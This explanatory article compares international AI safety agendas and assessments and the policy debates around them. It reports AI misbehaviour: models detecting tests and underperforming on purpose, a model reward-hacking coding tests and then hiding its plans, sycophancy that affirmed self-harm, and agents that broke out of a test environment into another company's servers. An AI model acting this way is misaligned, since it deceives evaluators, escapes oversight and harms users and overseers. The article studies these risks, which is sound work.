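# How international scientific bodies agree on AI safety research priorities, and what such agendas achieve without enforcement

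## What an international AI safety research agenda is

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a public list of the research problems that an international group of scientists, company researchers and officials considers most urgent for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe. It came out of the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025 and again in May 2026. Each meeting drew more than 100 people, from 11 countries the first time and 13 the second. This kind of document is called a research agenda, or roadmap, and sets out what researchers should work on rather than what they already know. The Singapore Consensus has no budget, and no company, university or government is obliged to follow it.

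One of its priorities concerns the tests that developers run on a new AI model before release, for instance to find out whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. These tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that some recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour when they do, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They give the example of Anthropic's Claude 4.6, which was tested by an outside group, Apollo Research. The model remarked so often on the possibility of being in a test that Apollo could not treat its own results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour and goals match what people intend. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to look for ways to remove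 the cues that let models recognise a test, and to build evaluations that are harder to game. Nobody yet knows how reliably future models will recognise a well-designed test.

### Basic terms

General-purpose AI means systems that can do a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do them. These include chat systems that write text and models that also handle images, audio, video or robot movements. Self-driving car software is excluded because it is built for one job. The two main international assessments of AI, discussed below, use nearly the same definition, so readers can compare them easily. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

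*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the agenda, describes technical AI safety research as work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out research on AI policy. It therefore covers methods for detecting whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, but not the question of whether governments should license the companies that train such models. It calls technical research necessary but not sufficient for the overall safety of AI.

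An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada each have one, and the European Union's AI Office does some of the same work. Most of these bodies can report that a model is dangerous but have no power to keep it off the market. The EU office is an exception because it also enforces legislation. Some institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later.

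The last distinction is between binding and non-binding documents. A non-binding document creates no legal duty, so nobody can penalise a government or company for ignoring it. The Singapore Consensus is non-binding, as are the declarations that governments have signed at AI summits. The EU's AI Act is a law, and a company that breaks it can face a fine. Enforcement is broader than law and includes any means of making a party act on a commitment, such as audits with consequences and conditions on funding or market access. A document can also be legally binding but weakly enforced, as many treaties are.

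Singapore now wants something firmer alongside its research agenda. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for institutions that can set safeguards and standards in a speech at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. A framework convention is a treaty in which states accept general duties and leave the detailed rules to later agreements. It binds only the states that join it, and Singapore's convention is so far a proposal.

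### Four forms of scientific agreement

An international research agenda is one of several kinds of document in which scientists and government experts from different countries have recorded their agreement about AI, and news coverage often conflates them. Bengio and colleagues call theirs a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". They wrote it for public and private research funders and researchers, and hope it will also inform policy.

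An assessment reviews evidence. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 independent experts advised on it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It is written for policymakers, who face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed.

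A signed statement is much shorter than a research agenda and usually makes a single demand. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and company executives signed it. It didn't include a research problem or an instruction to any particular body, which probably made it easier to sign.

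Government institutes can also agree on a joint programme of work for their own staff. The main example is a network that ten members founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have tested a model together and, in 2026, completed guidance for outside organisations that evaluate AI. The guidance covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable between evaluators and drawing out a model's full abilities, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, AISI.

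| Form | Example | Who issues it | What the issuers ask, and of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Singapore Consensus (2025 and 2026) | Scientists, company researchers and officials at a conference in Singapore | Funders and researchers should work on the listed problems |
| Assessment | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Independent experts under a chair, with advice from government nominees | Policymakers should use the evidence in their decisions |
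| Signed statement of scientists | One-sentence statement on extinction risk (2023) | A non-profit and its signatories | The world at large should treat the risk as a priority |
| Joint work programme of government institutes | International network of institutes (since 2024) | Institutes of nine countries and the EU | Members and outside evaluators should test AI in comparable ways |

These categories overlap somewhat, as do the people involved. The institutes' network published its own research agenda at its launch, on the risks of synthetic content such as AI-generated images and video. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sat on the committees behind both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Both editions of the Consensus also draw on his report for their list of problems. Agreement among these documents is therefore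 weaker evidence than agreement among groups that had worked separately.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

Governments first met specifically on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries attending adopted the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK_PLACEHOLDER

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports what it calls a landmark agreement on the opportunities and risks of AI and on the need for joint action. The summit had a cap of 100 people. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed voluntary commitments on the safety of their most advanced models.

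The institutes' network began work in San Francisco that November. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet on the launch from the American standards agency NIST, lists four areas of cooperation: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance across languages, and found that small differences in method could change the results. Governments and philanthropies also committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content.

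The third summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was far larger, with more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The French hosts shifted the main focus to investment and the spread of AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), was signed by 58 countries, including China, and by the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign it.

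The two governments had different reasons. A British spokesperson told reporters that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. According to CSIS, the Americans disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity and the environment. Neither objection was scientific, but there was a real political disagreement. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates to put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety.

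This prompted the first Singapore meeting. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped to write the Consensus, said that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Singapore's government brought researchers together on 26 April 2025, without waiting for the next summit, in India in 2026. Thousands of researchers were in the city at the time for a machine-learning conference. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, told the participants that they were there "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research" (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). The resulting Consensus appeared in May.

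Tegmark's point holds for researchers more than for governments. The organisers' page, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, states that the document aims to demonstrate "substantial consensus", and a meeting with that aim is likely to find some agreement. The contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to their views. The 2025 list of contributors includes staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes but nobody from a US federal agency. The meeting showed that people from rival companies, and from both the United States and China, could agree on a list of research problems. It could not settle the dispute over regulation that had divided the governments in Paris, and policy was outside its scope anyway.

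Meanwhile, official language kept moving away from "safety." In December 2025 the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The network kept its ten members and much of its work.

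In *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, explained that it was holding a second exchange because models had become more capable, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were expected to spread, and incidents were increasing. At the May 2026 meeting, the minister said she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the projects that the Consensus would prioritise, but she named neither the donors nor the sums (Teo, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). The second edition of the Consensus came out in July, with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

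The United Nations General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and their work is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. On 1 July 2026 they released their first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The next annual report is due in time for a second such meeting, in New York in May 2027.

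At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters, "The science is here," and added that what happens next "is now up to all of us" (United Nations, transcript of *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds developers to account. Their agenda provides neither the incentives nor the accountability.

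## How a research agenda differs from an assessment of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, and the United Nations panel's preliminary report are both assessments. The organisers of the Singapore Consensus call its 2026 edition an "agenda-focused complement" to the February report. The agenda and the two assessments cover many of the same subjects, but their writers had different jobs, and readers have to check them in different ways.

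| | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UN panel's preliminary report | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can general-purpose AI do, what emerging risks does it pose, and how well do ways of managing them work? | What does the evidence show about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI? | Which technical safety problems most need research? |
| Main readers | Policymakers | UN member states | Research funders and researchers |
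| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, for non-military AI only | No intergovernmental mandate; Singapore convened the meeting |
| Unit of output | A finding, with a statement of how good the evidence is | A finding, with disagreements and gaps noted | A problem to work on |
| Policy | No specific recommendations | "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | Policy research is out of scope |
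| What would show it to be wrong | Evidence against a finding | Evidence against a finding | A listed problem that proves unimportant or insoluble, or a serious omission |

### What the two assessments found

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only what it calls "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 scope is narrower partly so that the report complements the UN panel's work.

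The report found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. The report also covered loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

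Their evidence stops at December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure would have at least doubled by July, when the panel reported.

The General Assembly gave the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a much wider subject, and military AI is the only large exclusion. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons but covers jobs, schools, farming, human rights, children and languages. It found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China 15%. It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. When the panel presented its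 report, its central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Readers can check findings like these against other evidence, including the other assessment. The UN panel, for example, compares a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in AI-exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues report national studies from both countries that found no link between AI and overall employment, and other studies that found declines among early-career workers. The contrast may therefore have more to do with age than with country, a question that researchers could settle with better data.

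It is harder to say what would refute a research agenda than what would refute a risk assessment. A priority can turn out to be a bad choice because the problem was trivial, because nobody could solve it, or because the money would have done more good elsewhere, but none of these makes a statement in the agenda false. In 2026 the Singapore group gave societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse, its own section. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explain that growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new section corrected the first edition's emphasis without anyone having to disprove anything in it.

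An agenda also rests on factual claims, and some are bolder than those in the assessments. The Singapore group writes that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", and expects advanced hacking abilities to spread and cause disruption within months. If these forecasts prove wrong, the case for ranking those problems near the top of the list weakens.

### One finding in three documents

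All three groups discuss evaluation awareness. In the February report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. They treat this as a form of situational awareness, which they define as a system's ability to obtain and use information about itself or its circumstances. The definition covers only observable behavior, so it applies whether or not the system is conscious.

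One example in the assessment involves OpenAI's o3 model. Testers gave it a checklist of unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete. The model wrote in its reasoning that the tasks did not make sense and that this might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on a capability test after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The assessment describes the ability as fairly certain to exist, since both outside evaluators and developers have observed it in leading models. It presents the remedy as less certain, because new tests have reduced such behaviour without eliminating it, and penalising it can teach a model to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

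The United Nations panel also says that "AI models may understand when they are being tested." It lists this among the difficulties of measuring AI, along with companies largely designing the safety tests for their own models. The panel adds that a model that can recognise a test and deceive its testers could hide a dangerous capability by doing badly on purpose, whether or not a person instructed it to. One of several responses the panel describes is a classifier, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators could use it on a closed model only if the developer gave them deeper access than they usually get.

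In section 1.1 of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite the February report for the basic fact, spend little space proving it, and turn to the research needed. They want researchers to remove cues, make evaluations harder to game, monitor models for suspicious behaviour during tests, and design controls that future systems would find difficult to evade.

The o3 case illustrates what work on cues would involve. The cue was the task itself, because no real user would have set it. To remove that cue, testers would have to write tasks that resemble ordinary work and run them in a realistic setting, which takes more effort than writing a quiz. Work on monitoring and controls assumes, more pessimistically, that a model will eventually recognize any test. Evaluators would then need a way to catch it underperforming, and developers would need safeguards that still work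 when test results are misleading.

Other tasks in the Singapore group's agenda bear on the same finding, including developing methods for inferring capabilities that a model rarely displays or that are suppressed. The group asks evaluators to record the system's version, the test environment, how they drew out its abilities, and the assumptions that connect its behaviour in the test to a real risk. It also wants secure facilities where outside testers cannot copy a model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests they run. Without those details, a developer would find it harder to prepare a model for a particular test.

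The assessments give a reason to distrust a test result, while the agenda describes projects that a laboratory could start on. A funder would still have to decide what counts as success, because the agenda sets no target, such as how rarely a model must recognize that it is being tested for evaluators to rely on the results.

In the February report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues tell policymakers that they will have to decide how to support better evaluation, and whether to make rules about the access and permissions that AI systems have in sensitive settings. The report does not specify what the rules should be.

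### Why the assessments do not recommend policy

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that members of the public submit to American federal agencies, distinguishes issue advocates from honest brokers. Issue advocates support a particular policy and bring evidence that narrows the options, while honest brokers bring evidence that widens them. Both AI assessments are meant to be honest brokers in this sense.

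The UN panel's stated reason is that it expects its scientific character to make its findings "comparable across regions and resilient to political cycles". According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, not only for the few countries where companies develop AI. A government that opposes regulation can use such a baseline without first accepting laws written by others.

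The same consideration probably applies to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its advisers include nominees of China, the European Union, India and Saudi Arabia, and these governments would be unlikely to agree on a single regulatory model. The report might well have lost some of its supporters if it had recommended, for example, that developers be licensed.

Another reason is that evidence about a risk does not settle how much benefit a country should give up to reduce it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that keeping AI out of critical infrastructure may reduce its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the danger if safeguards fail. Scientists can try to estimate both effects, but they have no special authority to choose between them.

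This leaves politicians to call for action. At the launch of the UN report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), an instruction that the panel itself did not give.

Its findings nevertheless give governments a reason to hurry. The United Nations panel writes that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that it may not arrive until it is too late to decide. The February report describes a similar dilemma and gives equal weight to the danger of acting too early. The UN panel stresses only the danger of delay in this passage, although elsewhere it calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

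An assessment cannot fully avoid this problem, because its writers have to wait for other people's research. The UN panel can shorten the delay by publishing thematic briefs between its annual reports, as the General Assembly's resolution allows. The Singapore group (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) instead calls for prospective risk analysis, the structured study of accidents that have not happened yet. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use it routinely, but it is not yet common among AI developers.

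### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Some researchers think that demanding evidence can itself do harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence, but object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments neglect some risks altogether. They were responding to several prominent calls for evidence-based policy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made one when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made another in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*.

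Their argument begins with the quality of the evidence. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can detect a model that insults a demographic group more easily than one that subtly associates the group with bad qualities. And a technology can have a good record until it fails. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect the warnings before the tenth.

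Casper and colleagues then turn to motives. In past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries played up scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They set a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about the California bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also point out that *A Path* did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was Meta's vice president for AI research. The article later acknowledged unlisted affiliations in general terms. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

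"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate, provided that the regulation produces evidence. It distinguishes substantive rules, which restrict what developers may do, from process rules, which make developers examine and disclose their work. It lists 15 evidence-seeking objectives and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do considerably more to meet them.

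Bommasani and his co-authors wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", and in the same article called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Their position can be read as requiring more evidence the more a policy commits a government. A duty to report incidents needs little evidence because a government can repeal it fairly easily, while a ban or a licensing system needs much more because it may entrench the wrong safeguards and be difficult to undo.

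The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it looks. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence. For some of the disputed AI risks, there was little evidence either way. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that nobody has past data to calibrate a probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI. And if missing evidence always counted in favour of acting, policymakers could never dismiss a suspected danger.

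Casper and colleagues could accept much of this, since they mainly ask for process rules. The two sides disagree largely about whether the law should compel companies to disclose. Casper and colleagues complain that *A Path* recommends registries and incident reporting without giving regulators any particular role in them. That is a real gap, because a company with something to hide has little reason to report it voluntarily. The argument from missing evidence is much less persuasive for rules that restrict what companies may build or release, and there the reply seems right.

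*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, takes a position between the two. It supports evidence-based policy but counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, along with observed harms. It also draws a different lesson from the tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research and so left consumers with less choice and ended up in expensive litigation.

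Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, strengthens the case for early disclosure rules. A government that waits for pre-release tests to reveal a dangerous capability is relying on tests that the model may detect. A model could pass because it is safe or because it behaved well only for the test, and outsiders cannot tell which without access to the developer's records and systems.

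The two camps have worked together despite the dispute. Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, was in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with Bommasani and Kapoor, and Narayanan was one of the report's senior advisers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites a later article by Bommasani's group in *Science*, and Dawn Song, one of that article's twenty authors, sits on the Singapore steering committee. The two camps would probably have found it harder to collaborate on a document that said when governments should legislate.

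### Cases near the boundary

The Singapore group calls its agenda "not a policy document", but the 2026 edition opens with a list of research priorities sorted into seven policy areas. These include cyber misuse, child safety and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say the list is meant to inform research funding, standards and international coordination.

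A research agenda can sort its entries by policy area without recommending policies. A minister responsible for child safety, for example, can find the relevant work without the scientists telling her what to do about it. But some of the entries are not research problems. According to the section on child safety, the science is comparatively mature and the main constraint is getting companies to adopt common standards. The list also includes shared reporting of serious cyber incidents and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

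One way to tell a research task from a policy task is to ask who could complete it. A university team with a grant can design a better method for screening DNA orders, but getting every supplier to use it takes an industry agreement or a law. By this test, most of the Singapore list is a research agenda, with some policy included where the authors think practice lags behind the science.

The assessments also contain lists that look like research agendas. Bengio, Clare and colleagues identify evidence gaps "to guide future research". On loss of control, they note that detailed threat models (step-by-step accounts of how the harm could happen) are lacking and that it is hard to decide when a model is dangerous enough to justify mandatory safeguards. The United Nations panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity and the environment,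 and how much AI helps non-state groups to develop biological or chemical weapons.

A gap in the evidence becomes a research priority only when somebody judges that it is worth closing, that researchers have a reasonable chance of closing it, and that it should come before other work. The UN panel does not rank its seven gaps or propose methods for closing them. Most of the gaps belong to economics, environmental science or the study of institutions, whereas the Singapore agenda is mainly about the technical properties of AI systems. A funder would therefore support rather different research depending on which list it followed.

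The UN panel also sometimes comes close to recommending policy. It writes that AI agents are a step change "that demands action", that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a platform based at the United Nations is a promising place for governments, developers and scientists to talk. A strict reader could call these prescriptions. They are general enough that a government could agree with all of them and still choose almost any law, but they go further than the February report.

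The panel's first thematic brief, of 21 September 2026, is a harder case because it concerns a single event. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* finds no legitimate reason for an agent in that setting to reach the open internet, let alone another company's servers.

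In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system do so. He says all three have now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February report had listed much the same three factors, but it described only rudimentary forms of the relevant capabilities, found in specific laboratory settings. The incident made part of that account out of date within seven months.

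The event did not make all of the February report outdated. People stopped the agents, and the report reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it. The UN brief sets a lower threshold and applies the term wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The same event could therefore count as loss of control under the UN definition but not under the report's.

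One incident can show that something is possible outside a laboratory, but not how often it will happen or how badly it might end. The panel mostly respects this limit. It does not predict a severe loss of control, and it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. The immediate lesson it draws, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, follows closely from the facts of the case.

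The panel's more serious concern is that agents can acquire their own goals from current training methods, then deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The incident alone could not support this claim about AI agents in general, so the brief also draws on wider research into misaligned agents. Outsiders have limited knowledge of the incident. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, METR has said that its review will be short and limited to specific questions, and will not be a full investigation of the causes.

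## What a research roadmap contains and what it leaves out

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus open with an introduction that sets the scope and defines terms, then sort research problems into a few broad areas. A typical entry explains in a paragraph or two why a problem matters, what researchers have tried and what they could try next. The 2026 edition covers the field in about 40 pages and cites more than 270 works.

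### Scope and vocabulary

The agenda covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy research, though the 2026 edition goes slightly beyond this limit. It includes work on reputation systems and market rules for AI agents, and on why companies fail to apply existing safeguards, which is a question about organisations more than software.

The Singapore group leaves policy out of its agenda, but it calls for stronger incentives and says in its conclusion that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI risk. If that is right, the agenda omits research on what may be the larger problem.

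Song and colleagues explain that researchers' definitions often do not match, so the glossary only records how the document uses each term. They do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's.

The Singapore group had reason to be careful with the word "alignment," because researchers use it in different senses. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, even if it lacks the ability to succeed. The Singapore group says that scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's models have, and that in practice much research treats alignment as making AI behave as intended. A model that tries to follow instructions but often fails is therefore aligned in the first sense but not the second. Researchers can work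 from the same list without agreeing on a definition, but two laboratories that report progress on alignment may be reporting different things.

### Assessment, development and control

The 2025 edition sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be. It includes benchmarks, forecasting and "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task such as planning a cyberattack. Development covers methods engineers use before they deploy a system. Control covers monitoring and intervention after deployment, including off-switches and filters on a chatbot's answers. The group calls this defence in depth, meaning each layer should catch some of what the others miss.

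The areas overlap. Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its model to block questions about biological weapons. If the filter counts as part of the system, building it is development, but if only the model counts, the filter is a form of control. (The caption to the 2025 edition's diagram uses this example but seems to mix up the labels.)

For development, Song and colleagues follow a sequence of steps from traditional safety engineering. Specification means stating how the system should behave. Validation means checking that the specified behaviour is what users or society need. Design and implementation include choosing the data, training the model and building it into a product. Verification means checking that the finished system meets the specification.

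A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot and specifies "helpful" as giving answers that users rate highly. The chatbot passes verification because tests confirm that users do rate its answers highly. But people often like to hear that they are right, and the model has learned to agree with them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The mistake is in the specification, so only validation would find it. The 2026 edition describes a real case from April 2025, when OpenAI's tests missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

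Each stage has its own research problems. One proposal for specification is the "assistance game", in which the system treats the user's goals as uncertain and tries to infer them. Verification methods include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Formal verification offers a mathematical guarantee if its assumptions hold, but nobody can yet apply it to the behaviour of the most advanced models.

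The sequence works less well for AI than for bridges. An engineer can specify the load a bridge must carry, but nobody can completely specify a system that does thousands of different tasks for people who disagree about how it should behave. Song and colleagues call that disagreement "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest looking for accepted ways to manage it, such as voting.

Fixing a fault at one stage can also create another. In a case Song and colleagues cite, a model wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then found ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to obscure them instead.

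### What changed in the 2026 edition

The largest change is the fourth area, societal resilience, which grew from a single paragraph at the end of the 2025 section on control into its own section in 2026. The new section has three parts: monitoring how AI spreads and what people use it for, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify them online. Monitoring had previously been part of control. The events that prompted the change included largely automated cyberattacks using Anthropic's model and a sharp rise in sexual deepfakes.

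Entries now open with three short notes, headed "updates", "advantages" and "challenges". In the entry on monitoring AI systems, for instance, the advantages are that the tools are simple and that nearly all advanced systems use them. The challenges are that attackers can fool the tools and that training a model against a monitor's output can make the monitor less reliable. A funder can read these notes in a few minutes and learn which fields have working methods.

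The list of priorities by policy area at the front of the document serves as an index. It covers cyber misuse, child safety, open-weight models, biological and chemical security, mental health, consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, and loss of control. Each area has a sentence or two on what is at stake, then priorities with the relevant section numbers. The consumer protection priorities, for example, include measuring sycophancy and monitoring for vulnerable users. Some needs, including agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reporting, appear in every area.

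Other subjects lost their separate entries. The 2025 edition had entries on metrology (the science of measurement), off-switches, corrigibility (AI systems not resisting correction or shutdown) and "model organisms" (models in which researchers deliberately plant a fault to test whether safety methods detect it). The Singapore group explains its additions but not these removals, so readers cannot tell whether it thinks the problems less urgent, has moved them into other entries or ran out of space. The reason would matter to a funder already supporting one of these fields.

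### The companion report on AI agents

The 2026 edition comes with a second report, on managing the risks of AI agents. Unlike the first, it collects practices that companies and governments already use or recommend, and organises them into ten principles across three stages of an agent's life.

| Stage | Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give an agent only the permissions that its current task needs |
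| | Traceable identity | Make it possible to tell which agent acted, and on whose authority |
| | Auditability | Keep records of the agent's actions that nobody can quietly alter |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Find out how the agent fails, then release it in phases |
| | Adversarial resilience | Test the agent against attack, including through its tools and suppliers |
| | Multi-agent stability | Check how errors spread and build up among several agents |
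| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Keep checking that the agent stays within its limits, and contain it if it does not |
| | Interruptibility | Make sure that people can stop the agent and, where possible, undo what it did |
| | Legibility | Let people follow how the agent reached its decisions |
| | Human oversight | Put a person in charge of high-stakes or irreversible steps |

Least privilege is among the best-established practices, since computer security has used it for decades. For agents, though, the right permissions change with the task. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both the files it can alter and the network connections it can make, because a compromised agent could use either to get around limits on the other. OpenAI's coding agent runs with network access off by default. Official guidance in Singapore and China also recommends least privilege, but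 according to the companion report, it is not yet an enforceable rule.

Human oversight is harder to put into practice. Several companies make their agents pause for approval before consequential actions, but people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them. Anthropic and Perplexity both describe this as a weakness. In Anthropic's usage data, however, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The companion report favours relaxing approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

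The companion report treats agreement between independent sources as a sign that a practice is worth adopting. That is reasonable for a young field, and the report calls its findings exploratory, but several companies can adopt the same practice without anyone having measured how many failures it prevents. The ten principles cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but the report leaves aside agents that work as engineered and pursue the wrong goal effectively.

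### One entry in full: safeguards for open-weight models

Section 2.2.5 of the 2026 edition covers ways to make open-weight models safer, particularly safeguards that survive later modification. The 2025 edition had one paragraph on the subject, under robustness. The coverage grew because the best open-weight models are now only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, by the group's estimate.

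Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why the usual protections fail for open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI went back to an earlier model. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who has a copy can also switch off external filters.

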